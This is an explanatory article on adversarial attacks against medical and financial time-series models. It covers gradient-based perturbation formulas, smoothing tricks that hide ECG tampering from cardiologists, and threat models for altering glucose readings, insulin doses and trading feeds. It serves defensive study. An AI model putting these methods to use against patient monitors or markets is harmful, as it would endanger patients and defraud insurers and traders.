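# Adversarial attacks on medical and financial time-series models: the risks in patient monitoring and trading

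## How a small change to a signal can change a model's answer

A time-series model takes as input a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or a price history. Clinicians and device makers use these models to detect abnormal heart rhythms and predict blood glucose, and trading firms use them to forecast prices. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes its output wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The idea drew wide attention from about 2013, when researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Most of the vocabulary and mathematics still come from work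 on images, and some of it fits signals poorly.

### What the models do

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) explains that a healthy beat shows a P wave when the upper chambers activate, a QRS complex (the tall spike) when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave when the lower chambers reset. A model takes the trace as a series of voltages and returns a label for the rhythm. Much of the research uses recordings from a 2017 competition, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, made by owners of a pocket device with two electrodes who recorded themselves, typically for about 30 seconds. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* reports that the device sent each trace to a phone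 as sound, and that the stored files hold 300 samples per second. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) took 8,528 of these recordings and trained a neural network, a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, to sort them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a disordered, rapid firing of the upper chambers), other rhythms and noise. It reached an average accuracy of 88% on the three classes other than noise. Clinicians don't have time to look at everything in continuous monitoring, so a model like this can determine which stretches of the trace they look at first.

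A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a body-worn sensor that reports glucose every few minutes. Models that use CGM data usually forecast the next values from a window of recent readings. With a reading every five minutes, for example, a model might use twelve readings from the past hour to predict six values for the next half hour. Software can use the forecast to warn the wearer before glucose falls too low, or to adjust an insulin pump. Because the forecast is a number rather than a label, a study of attacks has to state how far the forecast must move for an attack to succeed. One sensible choice is to count an attack as successful if it moves the forecast across an alarm threshold.

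An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset, with their prices and sizes. An order-book model takes a series of snapshots of this list, often just the best few prices on each side, and predicts whether the price will rise or fall in the next few moments. Researchers often score it by directional accuracy, the share of predictions that get the direction right. Because the snapshots are made up of traders' orders, anyone with a trading account can change the model's input by placing an order.

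### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is the change an attacker makes to a signal, and the perturbation budget, usually written ε, limits its size. The unit depends on the signal: millivolts for an ECG, percent of price or dollars of orders for a market. The most common rule allows every sample to move up or down by at most ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general rule, in which the attacker chooses from a set of allowed perturbations that can be defined to suit the application. A reported success rate means little without its budget, because a large enough change to an ECG would mislead a cardiologist too.

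Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack alters the input to a model in use, for example by changing a patient's trace on its way to the model. A poisoning attack interferes with training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, for instance by adding mislabelled traces to a shared training set. In a backdoor attack, which combines evasion and poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger a chosen output.

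Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as getting the model to label a trace with atrial fibrillation as normal. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. Against a forecasting model, a targeted attack aims for a direction or a value, such as a glucose prediction that is too high. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so a 70% success rate is harder to reach when only one particular error counts than when any error does.

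In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and, under the full NIST definition, its training data and design. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe this as realistic for an insider or for a designer who wants to know the worst that could happen. A black-box attacker has none of this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, as someone who buys a commercial device can. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to fool a classifier. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

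A black-box attacker can also avoid most of those queries through transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to fool others trained for the same task. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to craft a perturbation, and applies that perturbation to the target. Wiedeman and Wang think transfer happens because models trained on the same task pick up the same fragile patterns. But it is erratic: in *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a survey of 127 papers, Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues (2026) found that transfer between wearable motion sensors ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the type of sensor and its position on the body.

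A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many inputs, including inputs the attacker has never seen. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that a single faint pattern could make image classifiers mislabel most natural photographs, and that the pattern carried over between networks. This matters for signals because an attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance and doesn't need to compute anything during live patient monitoring.

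### Finding the worst direction

Developers train a neural network by computing, over and over, how its error would respond to a small change in each of its weights. The same calculation works on the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The original signal, x, is a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered version. The model is f, its output is f(x), and y is the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse; for forecasts it is usually the average squared error. The gradient, ∇ₓ L, contains one number per sample, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that sample rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each number, so every sample moves by the full budget ε in whichever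 direction increases the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker's chosen answer replaces y and the plus before ε becomes a minus, so that the output moves towards the target.

A single step relies on the loss rising at a steady rate all the way out to ε, which is roughly true at best for a neural network. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

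xᵢ₊₁ = clip( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y)) )

The attack starts at x₀, which is either the original signal or a random point within the budget. The step number is i, and the step size is α, normally smaller than ε. If a step moves any sample more than ε from its original value, the clip operation sets it back to that limit. After a set number of steps, the last xᵢ is the adversarial input.

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better, which is a large part of why later studies use the method as the standard test. This is still a conjecture based on small pictures of digits and objects, and another method may break a model that projected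 gradient descent does not.

### Why random noise is a poor test

A linear model shows how tiny changes add up. Its input is 10 seconds of ECG at 300 samples per second, or 3,000 numbers. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and reports atrial fibrillation if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may move each sample by 0.02, which is a fifth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper if the samples are in millivolts.

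The attacker raises each sample that has a positive weight and lowers each one that has a negative weight. Every sample then adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, so 3,000 samples add 0.6. If the direction is chosen at random for each sample, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change is then typically √3,000 × 0.0002, or about 0.011. The deliberate changes are the same size as the random ones but have about 55 times the effect.

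Suppose a normal trace scores −0.3. The deliberate change raises the score to +0.3, and the model reports atrial fibrillation. The random change would have to land 27 standard deviations from its average to make the model report the same thing, so a tester could run a million noisy copies and see no failure. For random noise to typically shift the score by 0.6, it would need to be about 1.1 millivolts per sample. That is roughly the height of the tall spike in many recordings, and it would make the trace unreadable. The gap widens in longer recordings because the deliberate effect grows with the number of samples, while the random effect grows only with its square root. In a 30-second recording, the deliberate change shifts the score by 1.8 and the random change typically shifts it by 0.019.

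Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate changes. The test is still worth running to check how the model handles noise from loose electrodes and muscle tremor.

The factor of 55 comes from the number of input values in the ECG example (√3,000 ≈ 55), not from the chosen weights. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that for any linear classifier, random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest deliberate change that flips the answer, where d is the number of input values and size is measured as overall (Euclidean) length. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface between one answer and another, curves only slightly, and their estimates closely matched measurements on image networks. They also found that an attacker confined to a randomly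 chosen 1% of the possible directions (30 out of 3,000 in the ECG example) needs a change only about ten times the smallest one, so limited access to a signal gives some protection, but less than the 1% suggests.

Training a model on random noise also does not make it safe from attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the network on images with random noise added, using two types of noise, the error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%.

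It is less settled whether the linear arithmetic also explains why neural networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because networks behave almost linearly around any input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts them, reporting that the networks it studied were significantly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Wiedeman and Wang favour the explanation that models learn statistical patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person and are easy to disturb. The worked example is therefore best read as an illustration of how small changes accumulate, though experiments on real networks show the same gap between the effects of deliberate and random changes.

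### Where signals differ from images

*GENADA* (2026), a paper on generating time-series attacks, lists three constraints that matter more for sequences than for images: dependence between neighbouring moments, smoothness, and what is feasible in the application. These constraints come from how people record and use signals.

Experts view some signals as plotted lines, where a perturbation can be visible. The sign function shifts each sample up or down by the same amount, and on ECGs, Han and colleagues found that ordinary projected gradient descent left square-edged steps that no heart produces. They smoothed their perturbations to remove these steps. Visual inspection offers less protection in trading, because a cardiologist may review a flagged trace but nobody inspects each snapshot of an order book.

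Signals also pass through filters. The competition's ECG files keep only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 cycles per second, so the filter would remove a perturbation that flips direction at every sample if it entered before that step. A 10-second trace limited to that band has only about 790 independent values, not 3,000. By the square-root rule, the advantage of deliberate change over random noise therefore falls from about 55 to about 28, which is still large. This reduction does not apply to a change made after filtering, for example in the stored file.

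A recording with several channels can also be checked for consistency between them. In a standard ECG, lead II equals the sum of leads I and III. An attacker who perturbs each lead separately breaks this relationship, which simple software could detect.

Forecasting models work on overlapping windows. If each window holds twelve glucose readings, a single reading appears in twelve successive inputs, each time in a different position. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that most published attacks compute a new perturbation for every window and so give the same moment conflicting values, although a real sensor reading or recorded price can have only one. Their method gives each moment a single value by combining the gradients from all the windows that contain it. They found that forecasters remain vulnerable under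 this rule, though effective perturbations are harder to find. Attack results that ignore the overlap probably overstate what someone tampering with a live feed could do.

Finally, people or machines often act on a live model's answer before the correct answer is known. The gradient formulas contain the correct answer, y, which an attacker can work out by looking at a stored ECG. An attacker altering a live price feed has to use a guess or a chosen target instead, because y is a future price. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who knew the model fully but had only a recent stretch of household electricity data. By changing fewer than 10% of the time steps, this attacker increased the forecast error by a factor of up to 2.42. However, the paper measured the error only at the attacked steps. It describes these as moments when the model was confident,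 but its selection rule picks steps with unusually wide prediction intervals, which ordinarily indicate low confidence. Some of the error may therefore come from steps that were hard to forecast anyway.

In most such experiments, the attacker edits numbers that are already in a computer. Kurniawan and colleagues found tests on physical hardware only for WiFi and radar sensing, and none for wearable motion sensors.

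## Finding out who can reach the signal, and why they would

Outside an experiment, an attacker has to reach the signal somewhere between its source and the model. The point of access determines how much they can change, how long they have to do it, and who might notice.

### From the body to the clinician or the pump

Home heart monitoring has no standard design, so Ono, Sugawara and colleagues drew up a reference model in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021). A wearable device records the patient's heart during daily life and sends the trace to a central classifier, and clinicians base their decisions on the results. Along the way, electrodes pick up a voltage, a circuit amplifies and filters it, a converter turns it into numbers, and software cuts the series into separate heartbeats for the classifier to label.

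The wearer and the hospital staff who maintain the device can reach both it and the electrodes, and the manufacturer can change the circuit before either of them receives it. A stranger might be able to interfere from nearby. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work that distorted the readings of cardiac devices with electromagnetic waves. But someone nearby doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, has to get the change past the device's filters, and risks discovery for as long as they stay. An attack is easier once the trace is a stored file. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cardiologist who handles patients' recordings could reach it then, as could a hacker who intercepts uploads to a cloud service. Either could tailor a perturbation to a single recording.

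A glucose reading passes through several devices. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the monitor sends each reading over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to an app on the wearer's phone. The app forwards it over the internet to a server, where a model predicts the wearer's glucose, and the system works out an insulin dose from the prediction. The dose then appears on the phone or goes straight to a pump.

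Someone within radio range could alter the reading on its way to the phone. Malicious software could alter it on the phone, and an intruder who controls a router could alter it between the phone and the server. The company that runs the server, or anyone who breaks into the server, could change the stored values. Wearers can also enter false meals or finger-prick readings. Different companies may make the monitor, the phone, the app and the pump, so it's quite possible that none of them has examined the whole path.

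Read-only access also helps an attacker. Someone who can see the wearer's meals and insulin doses can choose false glucose values that fit them and are more likely to pass as real. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that a leak can therefore look minor when a tester examines one device alone but be serious for the whole system. They also describe a slower attack in hospitals, where many patients share the same sensors and some models retrain on recent data. Someone who controlled a shared sensor for long enough could poison the training set.

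### Who gains from a wrong reading

Ono and colleagues list four kinds of attacker on a heart-monitoring service, all of them after money.

| Attacker | Possible motive | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hide an abnormal rhythm to avoid the cost of treatment | Wears the device, but has limited means of tampering with it |
| Hospital staff | Create a false diagnosis and bill for unnecessary procedures | Maintain the device and may know how the classifier works |
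| Device manufacturer | Share the profits of a dishonest hospital | Can build changes into the hardware |
| Insurer or pharmacy | Profit from the resulting diagnoses | Very little, so would need an accomplice |

They consider hospital staff the most likely attackers. Their own hardware attack had modest success even with full knowledge of the model, which they would expect staff to have more than anyone else. The altered beats were also conspicuous enough to make a specialist suspicious, but that matters less if the specialist is the attacker.

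Insurers may have more access than the table suggests. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical insurer that must pay for surgery whenever a model confirms a diagnosis. The insurer adds noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. An insurer can't touch the sensor, but it could alter the file if the file passed through its computers before reaching the model. The paper also names sponsors of clinical trials as possible attackers, because a drug's approval could depend on what a model measures in patients' scans.

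There is plenty of evidence for the motive. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. He didn't need to fool a model, but they argue that insurers will start to require a model's confirmation before they pay, which will give people like him a reason to attack it. The fraud motive for attacking a given ECG product therefore depends on whether anyone uses its output to decide whether to pay.

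Attackers may also have motives other than money. Elnawawy and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to injure a particular person by causing a wrong insulin dose. They knew of no real attack on a glucose management system when they wrote, but some people take the threat to medical devices seriously. In 2013, former US Vice President Dick Cheney revealed that the wireless function of his heart implant had been turned off because he feared an assassination attempt.

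### A survey of 20 authorised devices

Elnawawy and colleagues also examined real products. By late 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 521 devices, including software, that use machine learning. The researchers picked 20 by hand, aiming for at least one from each medical specialty, a range of tasks, products for both hospital and home, and equal numbers of standalone programs and programs sold with their own hardware. They also needed enough public information about each product, which ruled out dentistry and haematology and left 13 of the 15 specialties. A hand-picked sample can show that a problem exists but not how common it is among the other 501 devices.

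For each device, the researchers identified the type of model, looked for a published attack on that type, and searched for known weaknesses in the equipment that feeds it data. Nine of the 20 devices use third-party equipment with a known weakness, seven use no third-party equipment, and the search found nothing for the other four. An attacker can exploit some of these weaknesses over the internet but must be nearby to exploit others. The weaknesses can be easy to miss. The researchers found no known flaw in the camera that supplies images to IDx-DR, a program that detects eye disease, but the camera came with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known flaws.

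The manufacturers' public filings contain little about any of this. Eleven of the 20 cite no guideline for assessing security risk. Elnawawy and colleagues judged that over 80% of the manufacturers either gave no information about their assessment or used inadequate methods, and that even those who considered security rarely considered connected equipment. The filing for IDx-DR, for example, covers the security of the software in some detail but not that of the camera. These filings are summaries, though, so they may omit work that a company did.

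The evidence that the models themselves are vulnerable is much weaker. For six of the 20 devices, the researchers had to guess the type of model from the task it performs. Some of the published attacks also don't fit the devices well. The one listed for WellDoc BlueStar, a diabetes program that takes in numbers, comes from a paper on photographs of the retina. The researchers say that finding a published attack does not establish that a device is vulnerable.

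The ECG program in the sample accepts data from portable monitors, and one manufacturer's monitors have a known weakness that a nearby attacker could exploit. None of the three diabetes products had a known weakness in third-party sensors. The concern with these products is their connections, such as Bluetooth, which the researchers chose as the entry point for their simulated glucose attack.

The survey now covers a much smaller share of the market. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The FDA says the list is not exhaustive. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology at 76% of the entries, which leaves fewer than 400 for all other specialties, including cardiology and diabetes care.

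### From the exchange to the order

In trading, orders based on the price signal also change it. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, describe a simplified version of this loop. Only trusted members can trade on the exchange directly, so other traders use a broker, who passes their orders to the exchange and sends market data back. The trader's software cleans the data and computes features such as recent trends. A model predicts whether the price will rise or fall, and a set of rules turns the prediction into a decision to buy, sell or hold. Any order then goes through the broker to the exchange, where it affects supply and demand, and so the next prices everyone sees.

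Three kinds of attacker could alter market data on its way to a trading model. An intruder on the connection between a broker and one trader can mislead only that trader. A dishonest broker can mislead every client who relies on its data, and can profit from knowing how their software will respond. A hacker who has broken into an honest broker's systems can reach the same clients without the broker's knowledge.

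Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, study an attacker who places real orders, which the exchange then shows to every trader, without breaking into any system. This resembles spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel to give a false picture of supply or demand. US law has banned spoofing since 2010. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing orders as adversarial perturbations made by hand, and warn that computed ones may be harder to detect.

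An attacker with this access can do much less than one who controls the data feed. They can add orders but can't remove anyone else's. Another trader may accept an order before the attacker withdraws it, leaving the attacker with an unwanted purchase or sale. The model's design can limit the attacker further. The models in this study take as input an average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. The average stays between the lowest and highest of those prices, however many shares the attacker adds at them.

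The two kinds of attack also leave different traces. A false price in one broker's feed will disagree with the prices other brokers report, so Nehemya and colleagues suggest that traders compare several sources. They concede that this costs money and that genuine feeds sometimes disagree because of errors and delays. Comparing sources does not help against an attacker who places real orders, because every source will correctly report the same misleading order book. But those orders go through an account the attacker owns or controls, so the exchange and the broker have a record of them.

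### Why not simply replace the signal?

Someone who can rewrite a heart trace sample by sample can also swap in a different trace, so it isn't obvious why they would bother with a subtle change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this problem for adversarial examples in general in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could tell from the original, and they couldn't find a convincing one. Researchers often worried about altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, for example, but knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Gilmer and colleagues did accept that a subtle change is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer.

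The best reply for ECGs is that a trace identifies its owner. Chen and colleagues note that heart traces are often as individual as fingerprints, so a system that compares each new trace with the patient's earlier ones could catch a substitute. A small perturbation leaves those individual features in place. Finlayson and colleagues make the same argument about medical images and add that an insurer could search its files for previously submitted images. Both replies hold only if somebody runs these checks, and neither paper shows that anyone does. An attacker could also forge a new recording, which *Jekyll* examined for medical images using generative models instead of small perturbations. A forgery that kept the patient's individual features would also pass the identity check.

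Human review gives an attacker less reason to use subtle changes than it first appears. Han and colleagues showed two specialists 100 pairs of original and altered traces. The specialists picked out the altered one 62% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%, and 95% of the time for a cruder attack without smoothing. So a smooth perturbation can often get past someone who is looking for tampering. But a genuine recording of another person's healthy heart would too, and it would mislead the reviewer as well as the model, whereas a subtle change leaves the true rhythm visible. In a separate test, the specialists judged that the original and altered traces showed the same type of rhythm in 98.6% of pairs, so a cardiologist who reread an altered trace would usually notice that the model was wrong. Subtlety helps most when the reviewer checks that a trace looks authentic but doesn't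 repeat the diagnosis. It also helps in borderline cases, where, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, even an expert would find it hard to say that the model had made a mistake.

In trading, automatic filters check the data instead of a reviewer. Nehemya and colleagues explain that errors are common in market data, so some trading systems discard abnormal changes, and regulators watch for suspicious activity. Their attacker therefore shifts prices by only about 0.02%, or two cents on a $100 share, which could pass for a routine error. An attacker who places orders also has reason to keep the change small, because they can't replace the order book, and every order they add ties up capital and might execute.

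The objection holds wherever checks on the signal are loose or absent. In the glucose experiment by Elnawawy and colleagues, the attacker could set readings as high as 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the data, so the false readings had to be plausible but didn't have to be close to the true ones. The objection also holds when the attacker has a better target than the model. Someone who can send commands to an insulin pump doesn't need to mislead the software that calculates the dose, and someone who has taken over a brokerage account can simply trade with it. A doctor who wants to overcharge can enter a false billing code. Making the model resistant to small perturbations would not help in any of these cases.

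Gilmer and colleagues suggest describing an attack by what the altered input has to preserve, which is more useful than asking whether the change is subtle. An ECG in an insurance claim may have to remain recognisably the patient's own. A glucose reading may only have to be possible for a living person, and a price may only have to pass the trader's filter. The perturbation budget in a test should come from these requirements. If nobody looks at the inputs, a budget limited to changes the eye can't see may be far too small.

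### Questions to ask about access

- Who can change the signal at each point on its way to the model, and who can only read it?
- Does the model's output decide a payment, a dose or an order, and who would gain if it were wrong?
- Can the attacker work on a finished recording, or do they have to alter a live signal without knowing what comes next?
- How many patients or traders would a single alteration affect?
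- What is the largest change that would get past the existing filters and reviewers?
- Does anyone compare the signal with an independent source, such as the patient's earlier recordings or another broker's prices?
- Could the same person get the same result without fooling the model at all?

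## Testing models that read heart rhythm

Most attacks on ECG models have been run in software, where a researcher edits a stored recording, feeds it to a model and checks whether the diagnosis changes. The best-known tests date from 2019 to 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards, so their success rates are out of date, but their methods are still in use. Researchers were still running the 2019 attack in 2025, and they still disagreed about what makes an altered trace believable.

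### The first smooth attack

Han and colleagues posted their attack as a preprint in 2019, and *Nature Medicine* published a version the next year. They used 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long. Of these, 5,076 showed a normal rhythm, 2,415 another rhythm, 758 atrial fibrillation and 279 only noise. The researchers trained a 13-layer network on 90% of the recordings and attacked it using the remaining 850 or so.

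The attack could change each sample by at most 10 microvolts (0.01 mV), a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. Projected gradient descent moves every sample by the same step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so after many steps a lot of samples sit at one limit or the other. Neighbouring samples at the upper limit form a flat stretch, and where the sign flips, the perturbation drops by up to 20 microvolts in a three-hundredth of a second. No heart could produce this pattern, which looks on a plot like a small square wave added to the heartbeat.

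Han and colleagues removed the square waves by averaging each point of the perturbation with its neighbours:

x′ = x + (K₁ ∗ θ + K₂ ∗ θ + K₃ ∗ θ + K₄ ∗ θ + K₅ ∗ θ) / 5

The original trace is x and the altered one is x′. The attacker adjusts θ, a list with one number per sample, each between −ε and ε. The operation K ∗ θ replaces each number in θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, giving the nearest the most weight. The five sets of weights cover between 5 and 19 samples, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds. A sudden drop in θ becomes a slope in the trace because the averages on either side of the drop use mostly the same numbers. The weights add up to one, so each average also stays between −ε and ε, which keeps the altered trace within the budget.

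Han and colleagues put the averaging inside the formula before computing the gradient. Rapid alternation then gains the attacker almost nothing, so the search settles on slower changes that still mislead the network. If an attacker instead computed an ordinary perturbation first and smoothed it at the end, the averaging would cancel the rapid ups and downs, and the perturbation would lose some of its effect.

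This attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. For a recording with atrial fibrillation, the attack counted as successful only if the network classified it as normal, whereas any wrong classification counted for the other classes. Only about one recording in eleven shows atrial fibrillation, so the 74% doesn't reliably show how often the attack can hide it.

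Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, checked the results. They almost always gave both traces in a pair the same diagnosis (246.5 of 250 pairs on average). They picked out 95% of the plain changes but 62% of the smoothed ones (65% for the specialist and 59% for the other clinician). Somebody guessing on 100 pairs would get at least 59 right about one time in 23, and at least 65 right less than one time in 500. So the smoothed changes were hard to see, though probably not invisible to the specialist. These results come from one network and two readers.

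Han and colleagues also found that many variations of an altered trace could fool the network. They took one altered trace, added fresh random noise, smoothed the result and kept it within the budget. They did this 1,000 times, and every version still fooled the network. Across the test set, adding noise still gave working attacks for 87.6% of the traces on which the original attack had succeeded. Joining the left half of one altered trace to the right half of another could also produce a working attack. A perturbation that still works after these changes doesn't have to reach the model exactly as the attacker computed it. The added noise was small, though, typically 5 microvolts before smoothing, and real equipment distorts a signal in other ways too.

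### Why the usual distances suit ECGs badly

Researchers who attack images usually measure a perturbation by its largest single change or by its overall (Euclidean) length. In *ECGadv*, Chen and colleagues argued that neither measure matches how people look at an ECG. Image values appear as shades of colour and ECG values as the height of a line, where the same numerical change is much easier to see. People also judge lines by their shape. A perturbation that raises every sample by 0.1 mV and one that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 mV are equal by both measures, but the first only shifts the trace upwards, while the second makes it look fuzzy.

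Dynamic time warping, which compares two curves after stretching them to line up, comes closer to human judgement. But a version of it took Chen and colleagues about 12 seconds per step of the attack, against 0.05 seconds for simpler measures. They used a cheaper substitute:

roughness = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

Here δᵢ is the change to sample i, so the formula measures how unevenly the perturbation changes from one sample to the next. The constant lift scores zero, while the alternating perturbation, which jumps by 0.2 mV between samples, scores 0.04. A steady ramp also scores zero, even though a steep one could move the trace far from the original. It therefore makes sense to combine the measure with an ordinary distance, which Chen and colleagues also tried.

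They attacked an open-source copy of a 34-layer network, trained on the same competition recordings. All their attacks were targeted, meaning that they tried to make the network misclassify each of 1,300 correctly classified traces as each of the other three classes. The success rate was between 95% and 100% with Euclidean distance, depending on the pair of classes, and at least 99.7% for every pair with the roughness measure. Their method searches for a small change that works but sets no upper limit on its size, and an attack without a limit will nearly always succeed, so these rates don't show that their network was weaker than the one Han and colleagues attacked.

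Chen and colleagues then showed 57 online workers an original trace with two altered versions and asked which was closer to the original. The workers chose the smooth version over the Euclidean one in 81% of comparisons. Three cardiologists also diagnosed 48 traces, made up of 12 originals and three altered versions of each. They gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including the Euclidean versions, which had odd little peaks. Smoothness made no difference to their diagnoses, probably because they judged the rhythm from the spacing of the tall spikes, and most of the changes were in the valleys between them. They noticed the changes but attributed them to instrument noise.

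Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can't edit the file and doesn't know when the recording starts. They computed a perturbation from one trace, filtered it, shifted it by random amounts and added it to 100 other traces of the same class. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time for every pair of classes. But the perturbation covered the full 30 seconds, and for most pairs the success rate fell a lot as they shortened it towards 5 seconds. The filters were also gentle, removing only very slow drift and mains hum. They lacked the equipment to test the attack physically.

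### From a file to an electrode

Ono and colleagues ran a physical test. Their classifier labels single beats instead of whole recordings, and its five labels include normal beats, early beats from the upper chambers and early beats from the lower chambers. They computed one short perturbation to make the classifier label any beat as an early upper-chamber beat, and another to make it label any beat as an early lower-chamber beat. In software, these succeeded 65.4% and 56.2% of the time. Neither perturbation was subtle, as their heights were 19% and 40% of a whole beat's.

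For the hardware test, a volunteer with a healthy heart wore an electrode, and the researchers added one of two perturbations to the electrical signal on its way to the classifier. They ran ten two-minute trials with each perturbation, injecting it 40 times per trial, and ten trials with neither. On average, the classifier reported about five extra upper-chamber beats per trial with one perturbation and three extra lower-chamber beats with the other. At the rates measured in software, 40 injections would have produced about 26 and 22.

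Filtering explains some of the gap. The system keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 50 cycles per second. Ono and colleagues designed their perturbations to stay within that band, but doing so leaves an attacker fewer ways to mislead the model. Timing is also harder on a live signal than in software, where the beat is already recorded, because the attacker has to predict when the next beat will come and the intervals between beats vary.

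Beat detection can also disrupt the attack, because software has to find each beat and cut it out before the classifier processes it. If the perturbation is too tall, the software can detect it as an extra heartbeat and cut in the wrong place. The software also rescales every beat to the same height, so a perturbation that lands on the tall spike changes the proportions of the whole beat. The equipment added further inaccuracies, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these problems weakened the attack.

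In the control trials, which involved no attack, the classifier mislabelled about 12 of the volunteer's 150 beats as early upper-chamber beats, more than twice the number that the attack added. A monitor this inaccurate would have a false-alarm problem even without an attack.

The attack caused more errors than the three extra lower-chamber beats suggest, because that figure counts only the label the attacker wanted. In the attack trials, the classifier called about 113 beats normal, compared with 139 in the control trials, and gave some other label to about 48, compared with 12. That is nearly one additional wrong label for every injection. Some of these may have been false beats from the detection step, since the total count also rose from about 150 to 161, but those would still be errors.

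### Twelve leads and believable disease

A hospital ECG usually has twelve leads, or views of the heart, recorded from ten electrodes. Much recent work uses PTB-XL, a public European collection of about 21,800 such recordings. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, ran the smooth attack from 2019 on an 18-layer network trained on this collection. The network's F1 score, which combines missed and false diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.796 to 0.532. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses, fell from 0.919 to 0.687. The attack still worked on twelve leads, but the results table omits the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attack can change each recording.

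In the same paper, changing where the recordings came from lowered the undefended model's F1 score about as much as attacking them did, a result that may matter more to a hospital. When the researchers tested the model on a Chinese collection without retraining it, its score was 0.546 before any attack and 0.392 after they attacked those recordings.

In *SCAR*, another paper from December 2025, Jia and Liao (2025) question the aim of making changes too small to see. They argue that cardiologists dismiss fine jitter as a technical fault, and that a change of 10 microvolts is too small to work as a universal perturbation because heart traces differ so much between people. In their view, making the altered trace pass as a real heartbeat to experts matters more than keeping the change tiny. The three cardiologists who blamed instrument noise in the *ECGadv* test support the point about jitter,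 though it matters less where nobody looks at the trace.

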